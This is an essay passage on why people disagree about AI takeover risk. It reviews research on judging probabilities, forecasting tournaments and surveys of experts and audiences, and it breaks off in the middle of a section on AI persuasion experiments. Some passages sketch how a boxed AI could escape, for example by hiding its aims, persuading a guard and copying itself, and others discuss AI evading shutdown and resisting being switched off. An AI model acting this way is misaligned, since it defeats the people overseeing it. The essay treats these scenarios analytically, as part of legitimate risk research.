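J. S. Carroll also asked some of the students to explain how the outcome came about, but explaining it added nothing to the effect of imagining it. This result fits the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily it comes to mind.

*Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (1991), a review by Derek Koehler, gives a different reason. To imagine or explain something, people temporarily assume it is true and ask how well it would account for what they know. While doing this, they look for different information, weigh evidence differently and neglect alternatives. On this account, any task that makes people treat a claim as true will raise their confidence in it.

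To follow a story about a machine that talks its way out of a box, a reader has to suppose that the machine succeeds, which can make escape seem more likely. Writing a report on why the box will hold can have a similar effect, because the writer has to suppose that it holds. An engineer who spends a year on such a report may become more confident in the box for the same reason that someone who spends a year reading escape stories may become more confident that the machine would get out.

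Imagining an outcome can make it seem more likely, but the effect may reverse when the outcome is hard to picture. Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues (2012), in *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease*, attribute the difference to how easily people can form the image. If this also applies to judgments about machines, asking a doubter to imagine an escape through unknown physics could make escape seem less likely, since there is hardly anything to picture.

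### Details that make a story more convincing

Two things can't be more likely to happen together than either is to happen at all. A flood caused by an earthquake is still a flood, so it can't be more likely than a flood from any cause. People who break this rule commit the conjunction fallacy.

Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, tested the rule on forecasts for the following year. They showed some people an outcome alone and others the same outcome with a cause added. 245 students judged the flood. The other forecasts in the table come from 115 people at a forecasting congress, most of them professional analysts.

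| Outcome in 1983 | Added cause | Average estimate without the cause | Average estimate with the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| A flood in North America drowns more than 1,000 people | An earthquake in California | 2.2% | 3.1% |
| The US and the Soviet Union suspend diplomatic relations | A Russian invasion of Poland | 0.14% | 0.47% |
| US oil consumption falls by 30% | A dramatic rise in oil prices | 0.22% | 0.36% |

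Tversky and Kahneman suspect that people find it easier to judge how likely an effect is given its cause than how likely the cause and effect are together. The first probability is higher, and it raises people's estimate of the second. Readers of Yudkowsky and Soares's takeover story could make the same mistake. They may judge how likely humanity would be to lose to an AI that already had microscopic self-replicating factories, then let that judgment raise their estimate for the whole story, in which the AI still has to invent them.

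People can judge a more detailed outcome to be likelier than a less detailed one even when the question doesn't use the word "probable", which they may take to mean something like "plausible". Tversky and Kahneman tested this with a bet. Students could win $25 by picking a sequence of colours that then appeared in 20 rolls of a die with four green faces and two red ones. One option was red, green, red, red, red. Another was the same sequence with an extra green at the start, so it could win only if the shorter one did too. But the longer sequence looked more typical of a mostly green die, and 65% of the students who played for real money chose it.

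Small changes to a question can prevent many of these errors. When Tversky and Kahneman asked students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one, 65% gave a higher figure for the second group. Only 25% did so when asked how many men out of 100 instead, and only 11% when they also had to estimate how many of the 100 were over 55.

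People arguing about whether a boxed superintelligence could get out could use this method. They would imagine 100 of them and estimate how many get out by any means, then how many by persuading a guard. They would find it hard to write a larger number for persuasion than for all methods combined.

Yudkowsky uses this research to warn about predictions. His essay *Conjunction Fallacy* asks readers how many details their favourite futurists add to their forecasts. *Burdensome Details* points out that none of the professional forecasters saw both versions, so learning to spot the comparison wouldn't have helped them. They would have needed to be suspicious of the added detail itself. A critic can fairly ask readers to be equally suspicious of the long story in Yudkowsky's own book.

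### What people remember the next day

Stories can also affect people's beliefs for longer than statistics do. Graeber, Roth and Zimmermann (2024) found in *Stories, Statistics, and Memory* that the effect of a statistic on beliefs faded by 73% in a day, compared with 32% for a story.

In the main experiment in their 2022 working paper, 985 people estimated how likely it was that a randomly chosen review of each of three imaginary products would be positive. They first saw a statistic about one product, for example that 4 of 13 randomly selected reviews were positive. For another, they read a story about a single review, such as one by a diner named Justin who got stale fish and a rude waiter. They saw nothing extra for the remaining product. They gave their estimates immediately and again a day later, with money at stake both times.

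| | Story | Statistic |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate change in estimate, in percentage points | 18.3 | 20.6 |
| Change still present a day later | 12.3 | 5.6 |
| People who recalled the kind of information and whether it was positive | 61% | 27% |

The stories were slightly less persuasive than the statistics at first, but by the next day they had more than twice the statistics' effect. Graeber and colleagues think statistics are easier to confuse with similar memories. In further experiments, the gap between stories and statistics grew as people judged more products. Asking people to imagine a typical review when they saw the statistic made its effect last longer.

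Someone who reads a gripping account of a gatekeeper who gave in, along with a table of games that gatekeepers mostly won, may weigh the two sensibly at first but remember mainly the story a day later. The same can happen with a doubter's story. A reader may remember an anecdote about a chatbot that failed to count the letters in a word long after forgetting the test scores published with it.

The experiment measured memory after one day, for products nobody cared about. People who argue about superintelligence usually return to the evidence many times, which should help them remember the statistics.

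### The possibilities nobody named

So far the research mostly gives reasons to distrust detailed stories. But people also give too little weight to possibilities that nobody has described to them, which can make skeptics too confident.

Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, showed students and experienced mechanics diagrams of reasons a car might fail to start. If a diagram leaves out a cause such as the ignition system, people should give a higher probability to "all other problems", but both groups were insensitive to what was missing. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, again found that people moved only part of the probability of the omitted causes to "all other".

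Doctors make the same mistake about patients. In *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995) gave 59 hospital doctors the case of a young woman with pain in the lower right of her abdomen. Half of them estimated the probabilities of gastroenteritis, an ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above", which they put at 50% on average. The other doctors saw a longer list that also named appendicitis, a kidney infection and pelvic inflammatory disease. They gave these three and "none of the above" a total of 69%, although together these covered the same possibilities as "none of the above" on the short list. Their average for gastroenteritis was 16%, compared with 31% among doctors who saw the short list.

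A doubter who has considered cables, radio and gullible guards is like the doctors with the short list. She may think escape by "some method nobody has thought of" is less likely than she would if someone named a few such methods. But the doctors' figures don't show how much she should raise her estimate, because the diagnoses missing from their list were ordinary illnesses that any doctor would recognise, whereas there may be no other ways out of the box.

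*Support Theory* (1994), by Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler, proposes that people assign probabilities to descriptions of events, not to the events themselves, so two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. Naming ways a claim could be true usually makes it seem more likely, and naming ways it could be false makes it seem less likely.

Naming possibilities can also push estimates too high. Redelmeier and colleagues described a 67-year-old heart attack patient to 52 experienced physicians and asked each to estimate the probability of one of four outcomes. The average estimates were 14% for dying in hospital, 26% for leaving hospital but dying within a year, 55% for living between one and ten years, and 69% for living longer. Exactly one of these had to happen, yet the estimates add up to 164%. Each group's average was also higher than the frequency in published studies.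 A believer who lists ten ways a superintelligence could escape containment may therefore be correcting for possibilities the doubter overlooked, or may be inflating the total probability, and we can't tell which from the length of the list.

The result also depends on whether the list gives a probability for each item. In a preregistered experiment in *The Unlikelihood Effect*, Karmarkar and Kupor (2022) told 376 people that everyone had a 58% chance of catching an infection from a flea bite. Participants marked how likely this seemed on an unnumbered scale, which the researchers scored from 0 to 100. The average was 56 among people who read about one kind of flea and 61 among those who read about seven, as support theory predicts. But when each of the seven kinds came with its own small probability, the average fell to 48.

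In another experiment, the researchers added a second cause that raised the total risk of a headache from 70% to 70.001%, and people judged the headache to be less likely. So even if a believer and a doubter agree about the total risk of escape, the believer will probably make escape seem more likely by listing routes without numbers, and the doubter will probably make it seem less likely by insisting on a small number for every route.

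Support theory doesn't cover every case. It predicts that the probabilities people give to a claim and its opposite will add up to 100%. Idson, Krantz and colleagues, in *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*, report experiments where the total was sometimes higher and sometimes lower. Naming the parts of a claim usually has a predictable effect, but it isn't reliable enough to use as a fixed correction.

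### Five steps at 80%

Suppose a believer tells this story about the box. The machine hides its aims, wins the trust of a guard whose child is ill, and persuades her to take home a file that is supposed to contain a treatment. The file runs on her computer without setting off an alarm, and copies itself to other computers before anyone reacts. Each step seems likely, so a listener gives each one an 80% chance, assuming that the earlier ones have happened. The chance of the whole story is

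0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.33

The story is therefore twice as likely to fail as to succeed, even though each step on its own will probably work. A listener who asks only whether each step sounds reasonable can easily miss this.

The result also depends on the figures. If each step has a 60% chance, the story has about an 8% chance, and at 95% per step it has about a 77% chance. A doubter can make almost any story look unlikely by dividing it into enough steps and giving each one 80%. Dividing this story into ten such steps gives it a chance of about 11%. But smaller steps should usually have higher probabilities. If two equally likely steps replace one 80% step, each needs a probability of about 89% to leave the total unchanged.

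The 33% is the probability that the machine gets out by the route in the story. People disagree about whether it could get out of the box at all, which also depends on routes the story leaves out. The next table assumes that the routes succeed or fail independently.

| Other routes out of the box | Chance of escape if each has a 1% chance | Chance of escape if each has a 10% chance |
|---|---|---|
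| 0 | 33% | 33% |
| 4 | 35% | 56% |
| 10 | 39% | 77% |

Real routes are unlikely to be independent. If every route requires the machine to hide its aims, and it has an 80% chance of doing so, extra routes cannot raise the total probability above 80%. A doubter can also reject the 80% figures, in which case a few weak alternatives add little.

The builders' account of why the box is secure may also be a story of this kind. If they have five safeguards that fail independently, each with an 80% chance of working, and the box holds only if all five work, it has just a 33% chance of holding. If the machine has to defeat all five, its chance of escaping is 0.2^5, or about one in 3,000. The two sides could agree about how reliable each safeguard is and still reach these very different totals, because they disagree about whether a single failure is enough for the machine to escape.

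### How both sides can cite the same research

A critic of a takeover story can cite the examples of the flood and the invasion of Poland to show that the story's details make it more convincing but less probable. A defender can cite the example of the doctors to show that people neglect possibilities that a list leaves out. Both would be right, because the critic is discussing one story and the defender is discussing every way the same outcome could happen. But the critic would be wrong to conclude that escape is improbable because one story about it is, and the defender would be wrong to treat the number of possible stories as support for the one in the book.

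Tversky and Kahneman warn that people who judge by scenarios tend to overrate the chance that a plan made up of likely steps will succeed, compared with an equally probable outcome that could come about in many unlikely ways. The failure of a careful plan is one such outcome. This warning helps doubters, because a superintelligence's careful plan to escape could fail in many ways, but it also helps believers, because a careful plan to keep it in a box could too.

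Finding a bias doesn't show that someone's present credence is wrong. Tversky and Kahneman accept that scenarios can stimulate the imagination and show that something is feasible. If a story about the box raises a listener's credence from 0% to 5%, it may have misled him or made him notice something he had overlooked. To find out which, he would have to judge the steps in the story. Redelmeier and colleagues advise doctors to compare possibilities described in similar detail. It seems sensible to do the same here, by reading a five-step account of an escape alongside a five-step account of how the builders notice and stop it.

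Most of these experiments involved students or online volunteers judging familiar things such as elections, illnesses and products. Doctors, mechanics and professional forecasters made similar mistakes, so expertise offers limited protection. But Tversky and Kahneman designed their problems to produce errors and say the results don't show how common such errors are. None of the experiments described here asked about superintelligence. People have far less experience to draw on there, so they might rely on stories even more, or they might discount them because they know how little anyone can check.

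The effects also look too small to explain the whole disagreement. In the 1983 forecasts, the largest effect came from an added cause that multiplied the estimate by about 3.4. If a vivid story had multiplied a believer's odds by 3.4 and a failure of imagination had divided a doubter's odds by 3.4, the two biases together would account for a factor of about 11. The odds of the believer at 20% and the doubter at 0.12% differ by a factor of 208, so correcting both biases would still leave a factor of about 18. However, this calculation uses the effect of one added sentence, and the estimates of someone who has read such stories for years may have changed much more.

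## What happens when people who disagree argue for weeks?

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people predict events, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. It asked AI experts and superforecasters (people with an exceptional record of predicting things like elections and wars) to try to change each other's minds about the dangers of AI. The tournament also covered other dangers, such as nuclear weapons and engineered diseases. Participants worked together, and the organisers rewarded them for sharing persuasive arguments.

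After weeks of argument, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. For AI catastrophes, including those that leave survivors, the figures were 12% and 2.13%. Neither group persuaded the other much, although they often agreed about what AI would do in the next few years.

Some readers blamed the format. The blogger Scott Alexander suggested that many participants had barely encountered the arguments about AI extinction before, and that even a smart person couldn't absorb them in a couple of months while answering a dozen other questions. The institute therefore ran a second study, on AI alone, with fewer people and much more help.

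### Eight weeks on one question

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes this study, an adversarial collaboration held in April and May 2023. In an adversarial collaboration, opponents have to describe each other's views fairly and agree in advance what evidence would change their minds. The journal version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, appeared in the December 2025 issue of *Risk Analysis*.

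The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two AI experts who had given extinction less than a 1% chance in the tournament. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject well, and the organisers expected each to give a catastrophe more than a 10% chance. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the charitable funder that paid for the study, recommended many of them. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

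They argued about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as either extinction or a collapse that kept the population below a million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. They used an online forum and held one-to-one video calls every two weeks, mostly with a moderator who made each person summarise the other's view. The sceptics also read a set of essays on AI risk and questioned outside experts, including one from the AI company DeepMind.

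| Chance of an existential catastrophe | Sceptics, start | Sceptics, end | Concerned, start | Concerned, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.10% | 0.12% | 25% | 20% |
| Mean | 0.54% | 0.46% | 28.4% | 23.8% |
| Range | 0.0000001% to 3% | 0.0001% to 2% | 4% to 65% | 2.4% to 55% |

The gap between the medians shrank by five percentage points, almost entirely because the concerned participants became less worried. The sceptics hardly moved as a group, though their median rose and their mean fell.

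Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them. Three of the six said that since the release of GPT-4, a more capable language model than its predecessors, governments and the public had taken the risk more seriously than these participants had expected. That reason had nothing to do with the sceptics, so the discussions can explain at most half of the decreases. Of the other three, one had learned more about how often animal species died out after humans arrived, one had come to put more weight on an AI takeover that stops short of an existential catastrophe, and one gave no reason.

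The size of the gap is not very informative on its own, because the organisers chose people who disagreed. This choice may also have made participants less likely to change their minds. The sceptics had already been through a tournament designed to persuade them and were still below 1% at the end, so the selection had probably excluded the most persuadable people.

Opponents in other fields don't reliably convince each other either. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had taken part in such projects. About 34% reported that somebody's beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no shift, and about 41% said it was complicated. Some of these scholars had run new studies together, whereas the participants in the AI project had only arguments and each other's forecasts.

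### Whether they understood each other

Rosenberg and colleagues set out four possible explanations for the disagreement. One was that people had not spent enough time on the other side's arguments or had not understood them. Readers had made the same complaint about the tournament.

In a survey after the project, participants listed the best arguments for each side. For their own side, the sceptics wrote that many things would have to go wrong in a short time, that killing everyone is hard, and that theoretical arguments deserve little weight without real examples. The concerned participants gave much the same list of sceptical arguments. The sceptics could also explain the concerned side's arguments that AI progress had been faster than expected and that nobody knows how to make an AI reliably pursue the aims its developers intend. They understood instrumental convergence, the idea that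 AIs with very different goals would all tend to seek resources and resist being switched off.

The match was not perfect. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary noticed that the sceptics' version of the concerned group's list left out the group's own first argument, that many things must go *right* for humanity to survive and some of them seem unlikely. The omission matters because the missing argument is the mirror image of the sceptics' own leading argument.

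Rosenberg and colleagues call their results moderate evidence against the idea that people disagreed because they hadn't understood each other, which seems about right. They allow that there may be a deeper kind of understanding than being able to summarise an argument, and that reaching it may take more than eight weeks. But it is hard to argue that the sceptics would have become worried if somebody had simply explained the case to them.

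### What a crux is worth

The second possible explanation was that the groups expected different things to happen by 2030. If so, they should be able to name events that would bring their views closer together. Participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes. The organisers turned the best into forecasting questions, and asked participants how likely each event was and how likely they would consider a catastrophe if that event happened.

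They then needed a way to compare cruxes. An event that would change your mind completely is a poor crux if you are sure it won't happen, and so is a likely event that would hardly affect you. The value of information combines the two. Write U for the catastrophe and C for the crux event. Then

VOI = P(C) × D(P(U|C), P(U)) + P(not C) × D(P(U|not C), P(U))

where D(q, p) = q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p)), with logarithms to base 10. D measures how much a forecaster gains on average by saying q instead of p when q is the right probability, if the score for each forecast is the logarithm of the probability it gave to what actually happened. Logarithms make small probabilities count. A move from 0.1% to 0.2% is a doubling, and often means more than a move from 15% to 18%.

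In an example from the study, Alice gives catastrophe a 20% chance. She thinks there is a 35% chance that by 2030 an AI will copy itself and avoid being shut down. She would raise her estimate of catastrophe to 28% if that happens and lower it to 15.7% if it doesn't. D is about 0.0080 for the rise and 0.0027 for the fall, so the value of information is 0.35 × 0.0080 + 0.65 × 0.0027, or about 0.0045. If an oracle told her whether the catastrophe would happen, the value would be about 0.217. Her crux therefore has about 2% of the value of a perfect answer, which is similar to the questions that ranked highest for the concerned group.

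Six questions had no value for the median person in either group, including some on popular topics, such as whether the American economy would grow by 4% a year and whether the government would require companies to test AI systems before release.

A question can inform both people without bringing their views closer, so Rosenberg and colleagues also calculated how far each question could be expected to narrow the gap between a sceptic and a concerned participant. The best question was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models can work out how to copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off "in the wild". One of the two versions of this question was the best crux for 49 of the 121 possible pairs.

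For the pair in the middle of the ranking, whom the study calls Blake and Yael, the numbers were these:

| | Blake, sceptic | Yael, concerned | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| If testers find the abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| If they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |
| Chance that they will find them | 15% | 31.5% | |

Good news would bring the two closer together, and bad news would drive them further apart, because Yael would react much more strongly than Blake. Rosenberg and colleagues weight the two outcomes using a compromise between the two estimates in the last row, about 22%. They conclude that the question should remove 5.35% of the disagreement, narrowing the gap from 22.7 points to 21.48. The percentage comes from a logarithmic measure of disagreement. Averaging the gaps in the table directly gives about 21.7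 points, a reduction of a little under 5%. Either way, the best question anyone found would narrow the gap by about one point on average.

The table also shows why the figure is so low. A consistent forecaster can't expect the result to change their forecast on average. If Yael is right that the chance of an alarming result is 31.5%, her expected forecast afterward is still 22.9%, and the expected gap stays at 22.7 points. If Blake is right that the chance is 15%, Yael's expected forecast is about 21.1%, and the expected gap shrinks by nearly two points. So the question narrows the gap only to the extent that Yael has overestimated that chance.

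For a really good crux, two people must agree about what an event would mean but disagree strongly about whether it will happen. Suppose one person puts the risk at 1% and another at 40%, but both would raise their estimate to 90% if AI caused explosive economic growth by 2030 and lower it to below 1% if it didn't. Waiting until 2030 would then settle nearly all of their disagreement. Blake and Yael are in the opposite position, because Blake's estimate would barely change with either result.

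The median sceptic would react more than Blake if the testers found these abilities, going from 0.1% to 1%, but thinks there is only a 1% chance that they will find them. Someone at 0.1% can't consistently expect to change their estimate much. If they thought there was more than a 10% chance of ending up above 1%, they should already be above 0.1%.

Better questions may exist. For a companion study, *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters and came up with 75 more questions. The METR question might also be unclear. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary pointed out that evading shutdown could mean renting space for spare copies from several cloud companies, or breaking into secure private computing clusters, which is far harder. So two people could agree that the testers had said yes and still disagree about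 what the AI had done.

People are also poor at predicting how events would change their forecasts. Given about ten minutes, the median concerned participant said two increasingly deadly incidents caused by AI would raise their estimate to 37%. When people spent about an hour on a similar question, their median answer was 17%, below the group's initial estimate, and individual answers ranged from 6% to 90%. Most concerned participants also said new policies would hardly affect their forecasts, but several soon lowered them because of policy.

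### Agreement over a thousand years

The groups were much closer when Rosenberg and colleagues asked about a longer period and a broader set of harms, including extinction, the loss of half the human population, and a fall in average well-being to below 4 out of 10. This tested the third explanation, that the disagreement is about the long run.

| Median chance of at least one of these outcomes | Sceptics | Concerned |
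|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| Between 2100 and 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| Between 2200 and 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| At any time in the next thousand years | 30% | 40% |

(The sceptics' first three figures add up to more than 30% because medians, unlike averages, don't have to add up.)

This result partly reflects agreement that AI is dangerous and disagreement about when, but the size of the gap also depends on which harms are counted. The final medians for existential catastrophe by 2100 differed by a factor of more than 160, while those for the broader list of harms over the same period differed by a factor of less than five. One reason is that sceptics find it hard to see how an AI could kill everybody. They gave a 1% chance that it would kill more than 60% of people before 2100, which is far higher than their estimate for extinction but well below the concerned group's 32%.

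Both groups thought AI would probably outperform humans in over 95% of economically important kinds of thinking by 2100, with median probabilities of 90% among the sceptics and 88% among the concerned. They disagreed about what would follow. The median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045 among the concerned and 2450 among the sceptics, three of whom said it would never happen. The sceptics expected a long tail of tasks that still need people, slow progress in robotics, and powerful systems that aren't widely deployed because they cost too much or society decides against it.

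Several sceptics objected to being called unconcerned. One thought even a 1% risk was high, and another saw no reason for policy to differ between a 1% and a 25% chance of most people dying. Some participants may therefore have agreed more about what to do than their forecasts suggest.

### How far to trust a long argument

The last explanation was that the groups disagree about something deeper than AI. Rosenberg and colleagues found that concerned participants were more willing to rely on theoretical arguments with several steps, while sceptics tended to doubt that such arguments help predict the future. One sceptic, called Gus in the study, had followed the case for instrumental convergence but doubted that the two sides would ever resolve their disagreement. He said he had spent enough time on thought experiments at college to be highly sceptical of them.

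Both groups agreed that a long chain of specific events is unlikely to happen. Sceptics thought extinction requires such a chain: an AI would have to be powerful enough, have the wrong goals, escape control and kill everyone. Concerned participants thought the same of survival, which would need developers to solve the technical problem, companies to be careful and governments to coordinate. A concerned participant called the first style of reasoning "default-success" and the second "default-failure". Multiplying probabilities can't settle which is right, because the result depends on whether a single failure is enough for disaster, as with the five safeguards on the box.

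A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary thought the concerned group might not especially like theory. History contains no superintelligence and no technology that killed everyone, so a sceptic can point to the record. Anyone who expects a break with that record has to explain why, which takes an argument with several steps.

Another commenter accepted this but didn't think it was an excuse, since long arguments about the future are usually wrong, however good the reason for making them. The commenter saw the failure of such an argument to sway a group of smart people with a good forecasting record as a strong sign that it isn't good enough. This seems fair as a starting point, but it depends on whether a good record of forecasting elections and wars a year or two ahead carries over to events decades away. Rosenberg and colleagues say there is no evidence that anyone can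 forecast technology well over such periods.

A third commenter doubted that this was a difference in worldview. If concerned participants trust long arguments about AI but not about other subjects, they may just be defending an idea they are attached to. The institute lists this among its open questions, along with whether people who trust theoretical arguments forecast better or worse than others.

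### An evening at Harvard

A much shorter event moved more people. On 11 March 2026 Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke at Harvard for about 13 minutes. He then spent 35 minutes in conversation with the physicist Greg Kestin, who raised counterarguments, and took questions from the audience. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the audience's estimates, before and after the event, of the chance that AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power if companies carried on largely unimpeded.

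About 180 people came, and 89 answered both surveys. Their median answer rose from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band. Most of them (54) stayed in the same band, while 29 moved up and six moved down.

| How much they had heard of the arguments before | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 9 | 0 | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 12 | 3 | +10 |
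| A great deal | 32 | 7 | 1 | +3 |
| Expert level, by their own account | 10 | 0 | 2 | −4 |

The one person who had heard nothing before also moved up. The newcomers' confidence in their answers also increased the most.

This audience was very different from the public and from AI researchers, whose median answer to a similar question in 2023 was 5%. People had chosen to attend an evening talk about a book with that title, and half of them didn't complete both surveys. Those who did answered the second one just after the talk, when some may have felt they ought to have been persuaded. Soares also co-wrote the study of his own talk, though the survey was anonymous and the paper discloses these problems.

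The experts' result is weak evidence, because even if they had been as likely to move up as people who had heard a great deal, there would have been about an 8% chance that none of the ten did. The trend across all the groups is more convincing, and it has an ordinary explanation. An argument can change people's minds when they first hear it, but those who already know it have already changed theirs as much as they were going to. On this reading, the Harvard newcomers and the participants in the eight-week study were at different points in the same process.

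People who knew the arguments well did not start the evening more worried than the rest, which is some evidence against the idea that learning the arguments reliably makes people worried. But everyone there had chosen to come, and worried people may have been the most likely to do so, whether they were newcomers or experts.

### Experts who hadn't met the arguments

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, makes the best case that ignorance matters. (P(doom) is slang for the probability a person assigns to an AI catastrophe.) He surveyed 111 people with training or experience in machine learning, mostly academics, and found that 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard the name.

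Their opinions formed two clusters. Some saw AI as a controllable tool, and tended to think future systems will have no goals of their own, people can always switch them off, and warnings of catastrophe are overstated. Others saw it as an agent that could become uncontrollable, and expected advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control. The first group knew less about AI safety research. Among people familiar with scalable oversight (the study of how to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% agreed that we can always just turn a misbehaving AI off, compared with 41% of the rest.

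Field suggests that some scepticism comes more from unfamiliarity with this research than from disagreement with it. But the correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was only −0.23, so differences in one account for about 5% of the variation in the other. Cause and effect could also run the other way, since people who already worry about AI are more likely to read about its dangers. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from a single fellowship programme, and about 90% of the people Field emailed didn't reply.

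His survey also included a small experiment in which each participant read one of four passages, chosen at random. The passages were a summary of the AI researcher Stuart Russell's fears, a dramatic account of the near future, an older warning about technology in general, and a magazine article that didn't mention extinction. None of them clearly changed opinions. Reading for less than five minutes is a weak test, but if people were sceptical only because they had never seen the arguments, the summary of Russell's fears should have had more effect than the magazine article.

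### What the public arguments turn on

Unlike all these studies, which had to ask people questions, Koçak and colleagues' study of podcast guests used only what people had already said in public. They first posted it in December 2025 and revised it in September 2026. Besides counting premises, they used language models to compare optimists with pessimists and look for the points where their arguments first diverge.

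In 82% of the 9,182 pairs of arguments compared on existential risk, the conclusions actually contradicted each other. About 40% of the underlying disagreements were about what causes what, 26% were about forecasts, 19% were about present facts, and 11% were about value judgements. Claims about present facts made up a larger share of the premises, at 39%. Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, for example, both regard extinction as unacceptable and agree about what today's systems can do, but they disagree about whether capability will arrive gradually enough for safety measures to keep up and whether people could recover from a failure.

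Koçak and colleagues sum up the debate as design versus emergence. Optimists treat AI as an artefact whose makers can anticipate and control what it does, while pessimists treat it as a process that can produce abilities and failures nobody foresaw. This split is close to the disagreement over unknown capabilities.

They say their results agree with the eight-week study, since neither found a moral conflict. That seems right, but their method would have trouble finding disagreement over how much weight a long argument deserves, which Rosenberg and colleagues stress most, because it sorts premises only into definitions, facts, forecasts, causes and values. For example, LeCun and Yampolskiy disagree over whether the history of countermeasures applies to disasters that allow no second chance. This counts as a factual disagreement in the scheme, though both men probably know the same history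 and disagree about whether it is a good guide.

### Ignorance, outlook or company

Ignorance of the arguments seems to explain some of the disagreement among newcomers, but very little of it among people who have argued for weeks. A difference in outlook fits the eight-week study better, but this explanation may just rename the disagreement. For example, sceptics' distrust of long arguments explains their forecasts only if they also distrust such arguments on other topics, which nobody has checked.

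People may also be influenced by their peers. Of the questions that would be answered by 2030, the most informative to each group was whether people like themselves would change their minds. For the sceptics, it was whether the median superforecaster would come to put the chance of extinction at 5% or more. For the concerned group, it was whether three of five named AI safety researchers would halve their estimates. Seven of the nine sceptics who answered the question about the researchers would not change their own estimates at all if that happened. One concerned participant would go from 30% to 15% if it happened and to about 34% if it didn't, while the sceptic in the same pair would stay near zero.

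This could be conformity, but Rosenberg and colleagues think it more likely that people would take a trusted person's change of mind as a sign of new evidence. That is a sensible way to use other people's opinions and roughly what Aumann's agreement theorem requires, except that the participants did this only with people on their own side.

Motives are harder to assess. One forum commenter thought concerned people had more at stake, because if they are right they are among the most important people in history, while a superforecaster loses little by raising their estimate to 2% or 3%. But a superforecaster known for resisting dramatic predictions may also have something to lose. The institute also noticed that the sceptics spent longer on each question and met more deadlines, and wondered whether the groups differed in personality.

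The study can't separate these explanations, because all nine superforecasters were on one side and the other side came largely through one network of people who worry about AI. Any difference between the two communities, whether in training, temperament or friends, would show up as a difference between the sceptical and concerned groups. Studying worried superforecasters and unworried safety researchers would help.

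### From risk to unknown capabilities

None of these studies included a question about whether a superintelligence could get out of a sealed computer. A forecast of catastrophe combines what an AI could do with what it would want and how people would respond. Someone who thinks there is a 50% chance that an AI could defeat humanity, and a 0.24% chance that it would try and nobody would stop it, arrives at 0.12%. Someone who puts the first chance at 0.24% and the second at 50% gets the same result. The median sceptic's forecast therefore doesn't show what sceptics think about unknown capabilities, and some of them expected AI to become extremely powerful.

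Rosenberg and colleagues identify four main points of disagreement. Two concern capability (how soon AI will far surpass humans at everything relevant, and whether killing everyone would still be hard for it), and the other two concern AI's goals and society's response. When sceptics said that a dangerous AI would need robots, concerned participants answered that it could work through computer systems, or through people it had bribed or blackmailed. These arguments were about familiar methods, which a sceptic can assess one at a time, and hardly involved strong uncontainability.

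The "powerful AI" that both groups expected by 2100 falls short of a superintelligence, since it only has to exceed human performance in most economically important areas. The sceptics' median date for AI displacing humans was 2450. Their reasons for the gap included slow progress in robotics, but the institute calls this answer preliminary and wants more research. The sceptics may also think superintelligence is very hard to build, or that it would be less powerful than believers suppose. Only the second would be a view about unknown capabilities, and a follow-up study could ask the sceptics whether they hold it.

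The finding about long arguments probably carries over best. The sceptics said they would take the danger more seriously if testers demonstrated it, and the METR question at least describes a demonstration. The claim that a machine would use physics nobody knows rests entirely on the kind of reasoning they discount, and there is no test to wait for. Eight more weeks of discussion would be unlikely to change their minds about it. The concerned group would become less worried if the METR tests found nothing, but they would have no such result to reassure them about unknown physics.

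## What happened when parts of the dispute became testable?

Nobody can yet test whether a superintelligence could escape from a sealed computer. But during 2026, researchers measured how well existing AI systems persuade people, and AI systems solved mathematical problems that had been open for decades. Both are relevant to the dispute, because to escape, a superintelligence would have to persuade a guard to let it out or find a way out that its builders missed.

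The donations that Import AI described come from the last of four persuasion experiments in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). The researchers published their plans for all four before collecting any data. In total, 6,923 people held 18,978 text conversations, each with a human or an AI such as Claude or ChatGPT, without being told which.

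In three of the experiments, people rated their agreement with a position on British policy from 0 to 100, chatted with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and then rated it again. The table shows how many points the human persuaders moved them, compared with a neutral chat on another topic, and how many points further than the humans the AI moved them.

| Human persuaders | Effect of the humans | AI's lead |
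|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants | 7.2 | 5.6 |
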